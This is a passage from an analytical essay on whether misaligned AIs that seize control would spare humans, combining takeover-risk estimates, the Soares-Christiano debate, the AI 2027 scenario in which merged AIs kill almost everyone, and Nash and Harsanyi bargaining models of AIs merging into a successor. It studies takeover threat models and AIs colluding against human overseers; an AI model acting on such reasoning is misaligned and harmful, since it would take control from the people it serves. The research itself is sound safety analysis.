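Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs would give up more than one thousandth of their resources for humans, which would overcome most of these problems. He therefore lowers the chance that a motive fails from 20% to about 15%. He also allows for AIs that have no wish to expand quickly. His final estimate is a 15% chance that industrial expansion kills everyone. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people or do something equally bad to them, and a 5% chance that the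 takeover itself kills everyone if industrial expansion does not. Together these put the chance of human extinction at around 25%. He expects about half of all people to die on average, since takeovers that leave some survivors could also kill many people.

The most relevant figure for an AI like B is Greenblatt's later estimate of about a 35% chance that AIs would, of their own accord, care enough about human survival to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on it. He gave this estimate after readers pressed him about the 85%, which included AIs that would spare humans only for an outside reward.

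## What exactly the AI would prefer

Estimates of how much an AI would give up for humans don't specify what it would be trying to achieve. "Caring about humans" could describe at least four preferences, and an AI could have any one of them without the others. It might value human existence, and be content as long as some people are alive somewhere. It might value granting people's wishes. It might want people to flourish, as they themselves would judge it if they knew more and had time to think. Or it might want something that resembles humans to behave in a certain way, such as thanking it.

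Suppose a 17-year-old asks a powerful AI to make her political opinions permanent, so that no argument could change them. An AI that valued only human existence would have no preference, because she stays alive either way. An AI that granted wishes would do it. An AI that valued her considered judgment would refuse, or make her wait, if it expected her to regret the change at 40. An AI that wanted thanks would do whatever produced the most thanks, which might mean replacing her with a creature that thanked it constantly.

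What people want can conflict with their flourishing even when no AI is involved. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI for human flourishing, argues that preferences are unstable and that what people want now often conflicts with what is good for them later. What helps people flourish may also differ between children and adults, and between scarcity and abundance. Philosophical traditions disagree about what flourishing is. An AI would have to deal with all of these problems if it wanted people to flourish, but not if it only wanted them to exist, since it could check that by counting them.

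### How many ways there are to care

In an online exchange with Christiano, Soares accepted that humans would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent one trillionth of its resources on fulfilling the preferences of existing weak creatures in precisely the right way. But he doubted that an AI would care in the right way. He replaced Christiano's word "kindness" with "pseudokindness" because he thought the ordinary word had too many other associations.

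An AI with this preference would still need to decide which creatures count and which of their preferences count: the ones they state, the ones their choices reveal, or the ones they would have after long reflection, which researchers call their extrapolated volition. It would also need to decide whether to let those creatures change. A baby wants milk and comfort and has never asked to grow up, and Soares asks whether an AI devoted to satisfying the baby's preferences would let it age.

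If each of these three questions has four possible answers, only one of which suits humans, then one combination in 64 suits them. The chance of a good outcome is one in 64 only if all the combinations are equally likely, which is the point in dispute. An AI that learned from human writing would have seen the usual human answers far more often than the strange ones, but it would not necessarily adopt them.

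Soares also doubted that humans have pseudokindness in its pure form. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but he would rather spend it on satisfying them in a way that also taught the fish the meaning of friendship. He guessed that people who met a young alien civilisation would teach it friendship too, instead of just granting its wishes. If he is right, the only minds known to care about weaker creatures also want to change them, which makes the human example weaker evidence that AIs would let people live as they choose.

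Yudkowsky and Soares generalise this in the online material for If Anyone Builds It, arguing that an AI's other preferences would distort any small preference it had. An AI looks for the outcome that best satisfies all its preferences together. If many versions of humanity would satisfy its preference for humans equally well, its other preferences determine which one it chooses. For example, an AI that wanted humans alive and also wanted a quiet, predictable planet might keep everyone sedated, because that would satisfy both preferences.

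They therefore distinguish between an AI with only some human values and an AI with all of them at a low weight. An AI with all of them might run a small but good world for people. If an important value is missing, giving the others more weight doesn't help. In their example, a superintelligence has every human value except the desire for novelty, so it repeats the same "best" day forever. With a larger h, it would devote more resources to repeating that day. They don't expect this particular outcome, since developers who could get that close could almost certainly include the last value too.

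Other examples in If Anyone Builds It involve an AI that reads human wishes too literally. It could hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It could also put digital copies of people into a simulated world and leave them alone, so whoever first mastered the controls would rule that world permanently. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers would not need to list every human value to prevent these outcomes. In principle, developers could give an AI a goal that refers to humans and to whatever humans are trying to do, and let it work out the details, but Yudkowsky and Soares consider this far beyond current methods.

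### Asking people what they want

Christiano thinks Soares makes the target look much narrower than it is, and he imagines a weaker species waiting for humans to arrive. The creatures can communicate clearly, and humans have no reason to kill them. One creature hopes humans care a tiny bit about being nice and will leave its species a trillionth of the universe. Another fears humans will have such strong opinions about how the creatures should live that the result will be as bad as murder.

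Christiano finds this fear implausible. Most people who wanted to help would ask the creatures, learn that they did not want to be murdered, and try something else. He accepts that some unreflective utilitarians might impose an outcome the creatures considered just as bad. But respecting someone's preferences usually includes respecting their autonomy, and an AI would not have to work out anyone's extrapolated volition to avoid killing everyone.

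Other participants supported him. One said that a helper who was afraid of doing harm could leave the creatures alone. Another argued that not wanting to die is such a simple and deep preference that almost any interpretation of human wishes would include it.

Soares replied that people might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Someone might let an AI remove their grief, then their boredom, then their restlessness, and finally be content to sit in an empty room. Soares thought giving people power before wisdom could easily ruin them, since many teenagers have foolish philosophies and some might commit to them permanently if they could.

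A commenter in a later discussion doubted that AIs would learn to care for people in a way that people accepted. The commenter argued that humans became good at caring for each other over thousands of years because people who received bad care objected, and often had the power to make others change. People living under a superintelligence could object but could not force it to change.

Christiano's reply is strongest against outcomes that people would recognise and refuse in advance, such as extinction, and weaker against gradual change. It gives no protection from an AI that wants people to agree, whatever their reasons, because the AI could alter them until they did. Greenblatt allows for this in the Redwood Research notes by counting people as dead if an AI drastically changes who they are without their informed consent, for instance by rewiring their brains to approve of it. He does not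 count people as dead if they agree to become digital copies, or would agree on reflection.

Soares had mostly expected that people would die, but the exchange made him think it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans and warp them in a direction it preferred. Christiano persuaded him that training might commonly produce preferences about existing creatures, enough to give this outcome at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. Soares could also see the argument working for an AI that granted wishes within a budget. He remained much more sceptical that an AI would do right by people in the way a thoughtful person would, so he raised his estimate of survival more than his estimate of a good life for the survivors.

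### Consensus-1

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a merger that preserves a preference about human-like behaviour, although humans do not survive. The merger happens in the scenario's "race" ending, where the fictional American company OpenBrain ignores warnings about its AI, Agent-4, to stay ahead of a Chinese rival.

In AI 2027, training has given Agent-4 a jumble of drives to make research progress, gain knowledge and influence, and impress the systems that grade its work. AI 2027 describes it as having no concern at all for human preferences, much as most people have none for the preferences of insects. But AI 2027 calls this uncertain, and considers it quite plausible that such an AI would care about humans to some extent.

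Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. The leading Chinese AI is also misaligned, with somewhat different goals. In 2029 the two AIs propose that both countries replace them with a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1. Its goals are a compromise between those of the two AIs, which want to avoid fighting each other, but the governments believe it will want America, China and everyone else to flourish. As in the gradual handover from A and B, a side that cheated partway would have to fight the part of its own infrastructure that the new AI already ran.

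At first, humans live in luxury, with most diseases cured and poverty ended. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides that they are too great an obstacle to its expansion. It kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and its drones hunt down the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for study or possible revival. By 2035 Consensus-1 has rebuilt the Earth's surface with datacentres and laboratories. Bioengineered creatures, which are to humans what corgis are to wolves, sit in office-like rooms all day, looking at reports of the work and excitedly approving everything. Their approval satisfies some of Agent-4's drives.

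Agent-4's taste for approval survives in its successor and then through a merger, and Consensus-1 still spends resources on it. But Agent-4 values approval from something human-like, and creatures bred for the purpose give it more reliably than people do. If Agent-4 had cared more about approval, or had more bargaining power, there might have been more of these creatures, but not more humans. The stored brain scans could likewise satisfy an AI that wanted to preserve human minds but did not care whether they ever ran again.

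*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) surveys the many goals that AIs might develop and explains that the scenario could depict only one possibility. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, recalled that the team had given the goals in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. He put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, since it could move them somewhere like Antarctica at little loss. Many of his co-authors had been close to 50% when they wrote the scenario.

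One reader of the Redwood Research notes thought this kind of ending would be typical. If an AI took over with some human-related goals left from its training, the reader expected crude simulations of humans praising its work around the clock in 99% of cases, though the reader called that number made up. Greenblatt agrees that AIs might acquire odd preferences about humans, because humans feature heavily in their training. He considers it unlikely that such preferences would cause many deaths, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably endorse something less specific than a wish about the people then alive. He gives an 8% chance that AIs with an active motive to kill people, or to do something equivalent to them, would cause many deaths.

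### What merging adds

In the opening example, only B cares about humans, and its slight preference prevails because A is indifferent. Indifference can also harm humans. Suppose A has acquired Agent-4's taste for approval, while B wants humans alive but doesn't care how they live. The table scores four outcomes from 0 to 1 on each AI's preference about humans, leaving out everything else the AIs want, and weights A's score at 0.9 and B's at 0.1. It also shows what changes if B wants humans to live as they would choose on reflection.

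| Outcome | A wants approval | B wants humans alive | Successor's total | B wants humans to live as they would choose | Successor's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans left alone | 0.3 | 1 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Humans altered to approve of everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Humans replaced by approving creatures | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Humans left alone, approving creatures bred elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

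If B only wants humans alive, the successor gets the highest score either by altering them or by leaving them alone and breeding approving creatures elsewhere. It chooses to alter them because maintaining one population probably takes fewer resources than maintaining two. This fully satisfies B, although Greenblatt counts what happens to the humans as death. Even if A's taste had a weight of only one thousandth, the successor would prefer altering humans to just leaving them alone, because B is indifferent between the two.

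If B wants people to live as they would choose, the successor leaves them alone and breeds the creatures elsewhere. It does so only if A accepts approval from any suitable creature. If A wants approval from the particular humans who trained it, the creatures have no value to A. The successor then alters people, because altering them scores 0.9 and leaving them alone scores 0.37.

Greenblatt's expectation that AIs would come to endorse less specific preferences is therefore reassuring about A, which might be satisfied without affecting existing people. The same change in B would be dangerous, because if B came to value humans in general, it might accept new humans in place of those alive today.

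Merging can also correct a flawed preference. Suppose A wants to grant everyone one wish, and someone wishes for humanity to end. On its own, A might grant that wish. If A merges with B, which wants humans alive, their successor refuses, because disappointing one person in eight billion barely lowers A's score, while extinction would prevent everything B wanted for humans. The successor can still grant harmless wishes, which B doesn't object to.

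Two AIs that both care about people might also want incompatible things. If A wanted people to stay as they were in the 2020s and B wanted to improve them, the successor could leave some people unchanged and transform the rest, or copy everyone and transform only one set. Soares considered a similar solution for his aliens, in which one copy of their civilisation got its wishes and the other learned friendship, but he doubted that humans would choose it. A successor could satisfy both AIs without asking anyone which group they wanted to be in.

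The parties might not settle such questions when they merge. Lifland told AXRP that Consensus-1 is technically one AI but might function as if it were two. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, Agent-4 and a Chinese AI merge somewhat like companies, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both working as one organisation. Each AI could then keep its own idea of what humans should be like, and they would have to bargain again whenever a new case arose, such as whether a digital copy counts as a human. If they instead built a single compromise utility function, they would have to include the answers, or a way of finding them, before they shut down.

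## What a compromise utility function does with a small term

The two AIs need a rule for combining their goals into a single utility function. Suppose Alexander's thumbtack AI, with 40% of the power, slightly prefers that humans survive, while the paperclip AI is indifferent to them. If the successor maximises the sum of the two utility functions, weighted by power, it keeps humans alive only if the thumbtack AI's h is more than 1.5 times c. This multiple grows quickly as the thumbtack AI's weight falls. Under a bargaining rule that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, h usually only needs to be larger than c.

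### Harsanyi's theorem

The main argument for a weighted sum is a theorem that the economist Harsanyi (1955) proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Under three conditions, a group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. The philosopher Greaves sets out these conditions in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The first two are that each member's preferences between gambles follow expected utility theory, and that the group's do too. The third is that the group respects unanimity. If every member finds one gamble at least as good as another, the group must rank it at least as high, and strictly higher if any member strictly prefers it.

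Three plans illustrate the reasoning: all paperclips, all thumbtacks and an even split. Suppose each AI values a plan at 1 if its own product gets all the resources, one half if it gets half, and 0 if it gets none. A coin toss between all paperclips and all thumbtacks is then worth as much to each AI as the even split, so the successor must also be indifferent between the toss and the split. A successor that maximises expected utility values the toss at the average of its values for the two outcomes, so it must value the even split at that average too. The same argument works for any odds. The successor's utility must therefore change at a constant rate as resources move from one product to the other, and a weighted sum is the only formula that behaves this way for every combination of the AIs' utilities.

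This argument depends mostly on gambles. Kenneth Arrow's better-known theorem on group choice in effect assumed people knew what each alternative would bring, and Mongin and Pivato (2016) credit Harsanyi with opening the way to a theory of social welfare under uncertainty. Harsanyi's original proof contained an error, but Coulhon and Mongin (1989) and others have published sound proofs.

Critics have particularly questioned whether a group's preferences should follow expected utility theory. If two patients have an equal claim to one kidney, many people would rather toss a coin than hand it to one of them. But a group that maximises expected utility cannot rank the toss above both of its possible results. This objection is weaker for a successor that the AIs design to maximise expected utility.

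The theorem does not specify the weights. In a weaker version, the successor only has to avoid ranking one option below another when every party likes the first at least as much as the second. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, a paper about cooperation between civilisations that cannot communicate, points out that this version allows a successor to give every party but one a weight of zero.

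It also leaves open the units for measuring each party's utility. *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (Garrabrant, 2022) explains that anyone who uses a weighted sum must decide both how much each party counts and how to scale its utility function. The weight and the scale are easy to mistake for a single number because they only appear multiplied together.

One option is Tomasik's scale, which sets defeat at 0 and victory at 100 for everyone. Oesterheld objects that such a scale can produce deals that some parties would refuse. For example, if a millionaire and a beggar with different tastes pool their money and give both sets of tastes equal weight, half of the millionaire's fortune goes to the beggar's wishes and the millionaire gets almost nothing in return.

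Other scales have the same fault. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, tests one that adjusts each party's utilities until they vary equally across the possible outcomes. In his example, two players would each get 0 without a deal, and their utilities already vary by the same amount. Maximising the sum selects an outcome worth −1 to one player and 3 to the other, so the player who gets −1 would do better without a deal.

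### Why 60–40 weights produce no thumbtacks

Let P be the share of all resources that the successor turns into paperclips and T the share it turns into thumbtacks, so that P + T = 1. If each AI's utility equals the share devoted to its product, a successor with Alexander's weights maximises 0.6P + 0.4T. Moving one percentage point of resources from thumbtacks to paperclips adds 0.006 and subtracts 0.004, so the total rises with every such move and the successor makes only paperclips. This scores 0.6, compared with 0.52 for a 60–40 split.

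*Respecting your local preferences* describes the same problem within one person. Two thirds of the person wants to save the world and one third wants to play video games. Since two thirds is more than one third, a simple weighted sum is highest when the person spends all their time saving the world, and the part that likes games soon stops cooperating. The thumbtack AI would have at least as good a reason to refuse, since it had a 40% chance of winning a war and would get no thumbtacks from the merger.

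Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, began instead with the conditions that a bargain between two equally skilled and rational parties should satisfy:

- No available deal is better for both parties.
- The units used to measure each party's utility make no difference.
- If the parties' positions are symmetrical, they gain equally.
- Removing other options from the table does not change the agreed deal.

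Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all four conditions. The parties measure how much each would gain compared with having no deal, multiply the two gains, and choose the deal with the largest product. If one party multiplies its utilities by a thousand, every product becomes a thousand times larger, so the parties choose the same deal.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can swap nine small items but have no money. Under the best deal, Bill hands over a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. Bill gives up the ball even though he values it at 2 and Jack values it at only 1, because he has no better way to compensate Jack for the pen. If the numbers were dollars and they could also pay each other, Bill would keep the ball and pay Jack instead. Each item would then go to whoever valued it more,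 and each of them would gain $9.

Treutlein describes a version for parties with unequal bargaining power, which drops the symmetry condition and raises each party's gain to the power of its weight. Suppose for simplicity that both AIs would get nothing without a deal. They then choose the split with the largest value of P^0.6 × T^0.4. An even split scores 0.500, a 60–40 split scores 0.510, and a 90–10 split scores 0.374. Giving everything to paperclips scores zero, because T is then zero. The best split is exactly 60–40, and for any other pair of weights the best split would also match the weights.

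Models of haggling also support Nash's rule. Treutlein cites work in which two parties take turns making offers, and each rejection carries some risk that the talks collapse. As that risk approaches zero, the outcome approaches the Nash solution.

The AIs should use the product to choose a deal, not as the successor's utility function. Suppose the successor can either split resources 60–40 while wasting 1% of them, or hold a lottery with a 60% chance of all paperclips and a 40% chance of all thumbtacks. The split is worth 0.594 and 0.396 to the AIs, and the lottery is worth 0.6 and 0.4, so both prefer the lottery. A successor that scored each final outcome by the product would violate Harsanyi's unanimity condition by choosing the wasteful split, because both possible results of the lottery score zero.

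### When the successor keeps humans

Now suppose the thumbtack AI's utility is T, plus h if humans survive. Keeping them alive takes a share c of all resources, leaving 1 − c for paperclips and thumbtacks.

Under the weighted sum, the successor would otherwise have turned that share into paperclips. Sparing humans therefore subtracts 0.6c from its total and adds 0.4h, so it spares them only if h is more than 1.5c. If the thumbtack AI has a weight of 0.01, then 0.01h must be larger than 0.99c, so h must be more than 99c. If the thumbtack AI has more than half the weight, the successor makes thumbtacks instead of paperclips. The same weight then applies to both h and c, so h only has to be larger than c.

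A small wish survives the weighted sum if satisfying it takes few enough resources. With a weight of 0.4, the thumbtack AI gets no thumbtacks, because each unit of resources spent on them adds 0.4 to the successor's total, less than the 0.6 from paperclips. It still gets its minor wish about humans if h is large enough. With the opening example's figures, where h is one millionth and c is one billionth, each unit spent on keeping humans alive adds 400.

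Under Nash's rule, the AIs compare the total utility they can divide with and without humans. Without humans, the total is 1. With humans, it is 1 − c + h, because the thumbtack AI counts human survival as part of what it receives. If h is larger than c, sparing humans raises the total, and both AIs can end up with more utility.

For example, suppose c is 0.02 and h is 0.025, both far larger than the realistic figures. Maximizing the weighted sum means abandoning humans, since 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.010 is less than 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012. Under Nash's rule, the AIs divide a total utility of 1.005 instead of 1. The paperclip AI gets 60% of that, or 0.603, all from paperclips. The thumbtack AI gets 0.402, with 0.377 from thumbtacks and 0.025 from human survival. Both do better than they would with a 60–40 split and no humans, although the thumbtack AI gives up all the resources needed to keep humans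 and a little extra.

The weighted sum applies the 60–40 ratio to each AI's goals, so anything the thumbtack AI wants, including living humans, counts for only two thirds as much as something the paperclip AI wants equally. Nash's rule instead uses the ratio to set how much each AI gets overall. The thumbtack AI can then take part of its share in the form of living humans, accepting fewer thumbtacks in return.

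A weighted sum can avoid the dilution if the AIs choose its scale after they have chosen the deal. Garrabrant shows that one can always rescale the parties' utilities so that the Nash solution maximises their weighted sum. Here, the AIs divide each utility by what its owner gets in the 60–40 split before they apply the weights. The formula becomes 0.6 × P/0.6 + 0.4 × T/0.4, which equals P + T. The successor maximises this sum, plus h if humans survive, so it keeps them whenever h is larger than c. Harsanyi's theorem is therefore compatible with both conditions for keeping humans.

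The rescaled sum gives every split between paperclips and thumbtacks the same score, so a successor that maximised it would have no reason to choose 60–40. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) suggests altering the parties' utility functions very slightly so that one split scores highest. The AIs could also write the split into the successor's instructions.

Nash's condition holds across the whole range of weights only if the thumbtack AI's share is at least c. If its weight is larger than c but smaller than about h, the successor spares humans and makes no thumbtacks. If its weight is smaller than c, the AI can't guarantee that humans survive, but it can get them a chance of survival. With a weight of one tenth of c, the best deal gives humans a 10% chance. When c is one billionth, this limit affects only AIs with almost no power.

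The condition doesn't depend much on the details of Nash's rule either. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* explains that if the parties have enough of something they can pay each other with, the Nash solution amounts to maximising the total surplus and dividing it. A rival bargaining rule, which compares each party's gain with the most it could have hoped for, then gives the same result. The parties could transfer some of their weight in the joint utility function instead of money.

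Even two AIs that choose their successor by lottery could improve their deal this way. If they agree on a 60% chance of a paperclip successor and a 40% chance of a thumbtack successor, humans survive only 40% of the time. But the thumbtack AI could accept slightly worse odds if the paperclip AI promised to build a successor that spares humans. If c is one billionth, raising the paperclip AI's chances by 0.6 billionths would fully compensate it. The thumbtack AI would gain whenever h was larger than c, and humans would survive whichever successor was built.

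### Cost, diminishing returns and opposition

Some concessions to humans take no resources. The successor might have two equally good launch routes, one of which passes through an inhabited shelter. If c is zero and nobody objects, any positive weight on the thumbtack AI's wish will make the successor choose the safe route. The strong form of Harsanyi's unanimity condition, which Greaves states, guarantees this choice because one party prefers the safe route and the other is indifferent. Under the weaker form, the thumbtack AI's weight could be zero, and the successor might choose either route.

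A preference that only breaks ties is less likely to survive than this suggests. The AI in an earlier example preferred a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, but would not give up a single atom for it. Expected utility theory cannot assign such a preference a number, because any number above zero would justify some sacrifice. Oesterheld suggests leaving such preferences out of the compromise because, when outcomes are uncertain, more important goals almost always decide the choice. AIs that followed his advice would drop the preference for humans before merging their goals.

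The all-paperclip result depends on each extra paperclip being as valuable as the last. Suppose instead that the paperclip AI's utility is √P, so each extra paperclip adds less, while the thumbtack AI's utility is still T. A successor that maximises 0.6√P + 0.4T uses about 56% of resources for paperclips and 44% for thumbtacks. At that point, an extra unit of resources adds the same utility in either use. The successor can therefore make room for humans by producing fewer thumbtacks. The thumbtack AI's weight multiplies both the gain and the loss, so it cancels, and humans survive if h is larger than c. If that weight is only 0.01, however, the successor again makes only paperclips, and humans survive only if h is more than 49.5c.

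Diminishing returns also make compromise more attractive in general. In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5, and Bob's goal has diminishing returns. Under the Nash solution, Alice spends about 1.85 of her units on Bob's goal, and Bob spends about 3.15 of his on hers. Alice's utility rises from 10 to 11.3, and Bob's rises from about 3.2 to 3.8.

If thumbtacks have diminishing returns, the thumbtack AI becomes less willing to give them up for humans as its share shrinks, because it values each remaining one more. For example, under proportional caring, an AI that would give up a fraction f of whatever it owns has h = 0.4f if it receives 40% of all resources. Nash's condition is still h > c, but this now requires f > 2.5c. With a weight of 0.01, it requires f > 100c, almost the same multiple as under the weighted sum with fixed caring.

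| Weight of the AI that cares | Weighted sum, fixed caring | Nash's rule, fixed caring | Nash's rule, proportional caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | h above 1.5c | h above c | f above 2.5c |
| 0.1 | h above 9c | h above c | f above 10c |
| 0.01 | h above 99c | h above c | f above 100c |
| 0.0001 | h above 9,999c | h above c | f above 10,000c |

If h is a thousand times c, as in the opening example, an AI with fixed caring would save humans in the first three rows of the weighted-sum column but not in the last. If AIs care proportionally, the choice of rule matters little, and the outcome depends heavily on the caring AI's weight. That weight may or may not correspond to its power.

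Dilution can also make humans' lives worse without ending them. Suppose shelters take one tenth of a billionth of all resources, and the thumbtack AI would give up a millionth for them. Preserving the Earth would take another billionth, and the AI would give up 50 billionths more for that. To the AI, shelters are worth 10,000 times what they take, and the Earth is worth 50 times what it takes. Under a weighted sum with a weight of 0.01, the successor builds the shelters and dismantles the planet. Under Nash's rule with fixed caring, it preserves both.

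The paperclip AI might also dislike humans enough to give up a share k of all resources to be rid of them, which has the same effect as increasing c by k. Humans then survive under Nash's rule only if h is larger than c + k, and under the weighted sum with 60–40 weights only if h is more than 1.5 times c + k. With the opening figures, they survive under Nash's rule as long as k is below 0.999 millionths, so the dislike has to be about as strong as the wish it opposes to change the outcome. If the thumbtack AI has a weight of 0.01 under the weighted sum, humans die even when k is only one hundredth of a millionth.

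Preferences unrelated to humans can have a similar effect, depending on how utilities are scaled. Suppose the thumbtack AI also wants some practically unattainable outcome, which it values a thousand times as much as a universe of thumbtacks. If its utilities are scaled from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best, thumbtack victory falls to 0.001 and the human term shrinks to a thousandth of h. With 60–40 weights and a weighted sum, h would have to be more than 1,500c. The opening example's margin of 1,000 would no longer be enough, even though the AI valued humans and thumbtacks just as it did before. Under Nash's rule, the change of scale would have no effect.

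### When the parties hold different beliefs

All these conditions assume that the two AIs agree about how likely each outcome is. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell proved in *Servant of Many Masters* that when the parties disagree, a Pareto optimal successor multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what happened. The successor also uses each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. It follows Harsanyi's formula with fixed weights only when the parties share beliefs.

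The weights shift because parties who disagree can both expect to gain from a bet. In the paper's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No robot with fixed weights can give both of them an expected value of 27.

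Now suppose the paperclip and thumbtack AIs start with weights of 0.5 each, so that humans survive whenever h is larger than c. The thumbtack AI gave some event a probability of 0.2, the paperclip AI gave it 0.8, and the event happens. The thumbtack AI's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the paperclip AI's becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which the successor rescales to 0.2 and 0.8 so that they add up to 1. The successor now keeps humans only if h is larger than 4c. If the event had not happened, the weights would have been 0.8 and 0.2, and the successor would keep humans whenever h is larger than c/4.

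The effect compounds with each bad prediction. After five independent events like this one, h must be more than 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 times c, slightly more than the margin of 1,000 in the opening example. If the thumbtack AI assigned zero probability to an event that then happened, its weight would fall to zero, and its wish would no longer count even if sparing humans required no sacrifice.

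The thumbtack AI would agree in advance to a deal in which the successor abandons humans if all five surprises occur. When it signs the deal, it gives the five surprises a combined probability of 0.00032, so it cares little about what happens to humans in that future. The paperclip AI gives the same future a probability of about 0.33 and cares a thousand times more about the resources there. Both therefore prefer this deal, and an efficient bargain trades away human survival in that future to give the thumbtack AI more in the futures it considers likely.

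The timing of the surprises matters because most of c comes from delaying the AIs' expansion at the start. After the delay, leaving humans the Sun means giving up only one star out of the hundred billion billion in the earlier example. A preference worth one millionth is then a hundred trillion times larger than the remaining loss, and it would take 24 surprises of this size to overcome it. The thumbtack AI's weight could recover if its later predictions were better, but that would not help humans who had already died.

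Critch and Russell assume that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees. Critch notes that this assumption is unrealistic when one party has seen evidence the other has not. The party without the evidence might give up some weight in return for the information. Two AIs that shared all their evidence before merging might have few disagreements left to bet on, in which case their weights would hardly change.

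Greaves cites a different objection, from the economists Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who argue that a group should defer to its members' tastes but not to their factual beliefs. On this view, the AIs shouldn't let a bet decide whether humans live just because they both like it, since they like it only because they disagree about the facts. But this argument is about what makes a compromise good, and two AIs that care almost entirely about paperclips and thumbtacks would have little reason to act on it.

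Critch and Russell point out that these bets also work only if the parties still honor them after learning who was right. Two countries that shared an AI might break the agreement at that point, but AIs that had merged and shut down could not. The thumbtack AI would therefore be unable to step in if its bad predictions had led the successor to abandon humans.

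## Whether shares follow power, and what coalition governments show

An AI's bargaining weight can determine whether its slight preference for humans has any effect, so the assumption that weight follows power needs testing. The main argument for that assumption is theoretical, and the best human evidence comes from coalition governments, in which parties of unequal size share one cabinet and one programme.

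### Power as the chance of winning

Tomasik, who argues that compromise has to follow power, measures power as the probability that a party would win a fight for total control. That probability depends on the party's money, political support, technology and rate of growth. A small movement with good prospects should therefore not settle early for little, just as the founders of a startup may refuse to sell. But waiting can go wrong, as it did for Groupon, which turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010. By 2012 its market value was less than that.

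A party's chance of winning sets only the least it will accept in a deal. Tomasik reworks his example of ecologists and animal welfarists to give the ecologists an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists 20%, so fighting is worth 80 to the ecologists and 20 to the welfarists. He assumes that a deal giving the welfarists w can give the ecologists 100 − w²/100.

If the ecologists can make a single final offer, they can leave the welfarists at 20, which is no better than fighting, and take 96. If the welfarists make the final offer, they can hold the ecologists to 80 and take about 45. Nash's rule falls in between, giving the welfarists about 34 and the ecologists about 88. Power rules out anything below 20 for the welfarists, the weaker side, but they could get more than twice that.

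A party can also have leverage that doesn't depend on its chance of winning. Tomasik imagines an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and which has twice the power of an AI whose goal is to make staples. If shares followed power alone, the staple AI would get a third of the resources. But if it knows how to make staples with paperclips inside them, it can offer to do so in return for more than a third, and both AIs gain. An AI that cared about humans could likewise raise its weight if it could advance its rival's goal while giving up little of its own.

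### Being left out of the deal

When two AIs bargain, one can exclude the other only by fighting it, but with three, two can merge and leave the third with nothing. Tomasik notes that a compromise every party prefers to fighting may still collapse, because a subgroup can do better by breaking away.

Baron and Ferejohn published the standard model of this problem, designed for legislatures, in 1989. *Gamson's Law versus Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory* (Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli, 2004) explains the version with three equal parties and majority rule. A randomly chosen party proposes how to divide a prize, and the others vote on the proposal. If it fails, the process repeats with a new random draw. The parties are in identical positions before each draw, so each can expect a third of the prize on average if the vote fails. A party will therefore accept an offer of a third. The proposer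 needs only one other vote, so it offers a third to one party, keeps two thirds and gives the last party nothing.

Suppose three equally powerful AIs are bargaining, any two can impose a deal on the third, and only B cares about humans. B makes the proposal a third of the time. When another AI proposes, it picks B as its partner half the time. B is therefore part of the deal two-thirds of the time, and humans survive in those cases if B's preference is strong enough. In the remaining cases, two indifferent AIs build a successor that has no reason to spare humans. With five AIs and a majority of three, B's chance of inclusion falls to 60%, and under majority rule it approaches one half as the number of AIs grows. A three-way war would be worse, since B would win only a third of the time. If all three merged, B could not be excluded.

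A weak party is not always more likely to be left out of a coalition. Albarello (2023), in *Coalition policy in multiparty governments*, explains that a party with little chance of leading the next attempt to form a government can expect less from waiting, so it is easier to satisfy. Fréchette and colleagues consider three parties with 45, 45 and 9 votes, where any two make a majority and each party's chance of proposing matches its share of the votes. Under the Baron-Ferejohn model, the large parties should invite the small one 90% of the time.

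But this helps a weak party only if its votes complete a majority. A party with 90% of the seats wins every vote without a partner, whereas an AI with 90% of the power would still lose one war in ten. So A, unlike a majority party, has a reason to offer B something in return for its agreement.

People in laboratory experiments are less greedy than the model predicts, but nearly as willing to exclude others. Fréchette and colleagues report an experiment in which groups of three students with equal votes divided $30. Experienced proposers kept 55% on average, rather than the predicted 67%, because partners rejected offers near a third too often for those offers to be profitable. Still, 77% of the experienced groups' deals left one player with nothing. In a variant where players took turns demanding a share, 97% did. In the $30 experiment, players voted according to their own share and gave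 almost no weight to what the worst-off player got.

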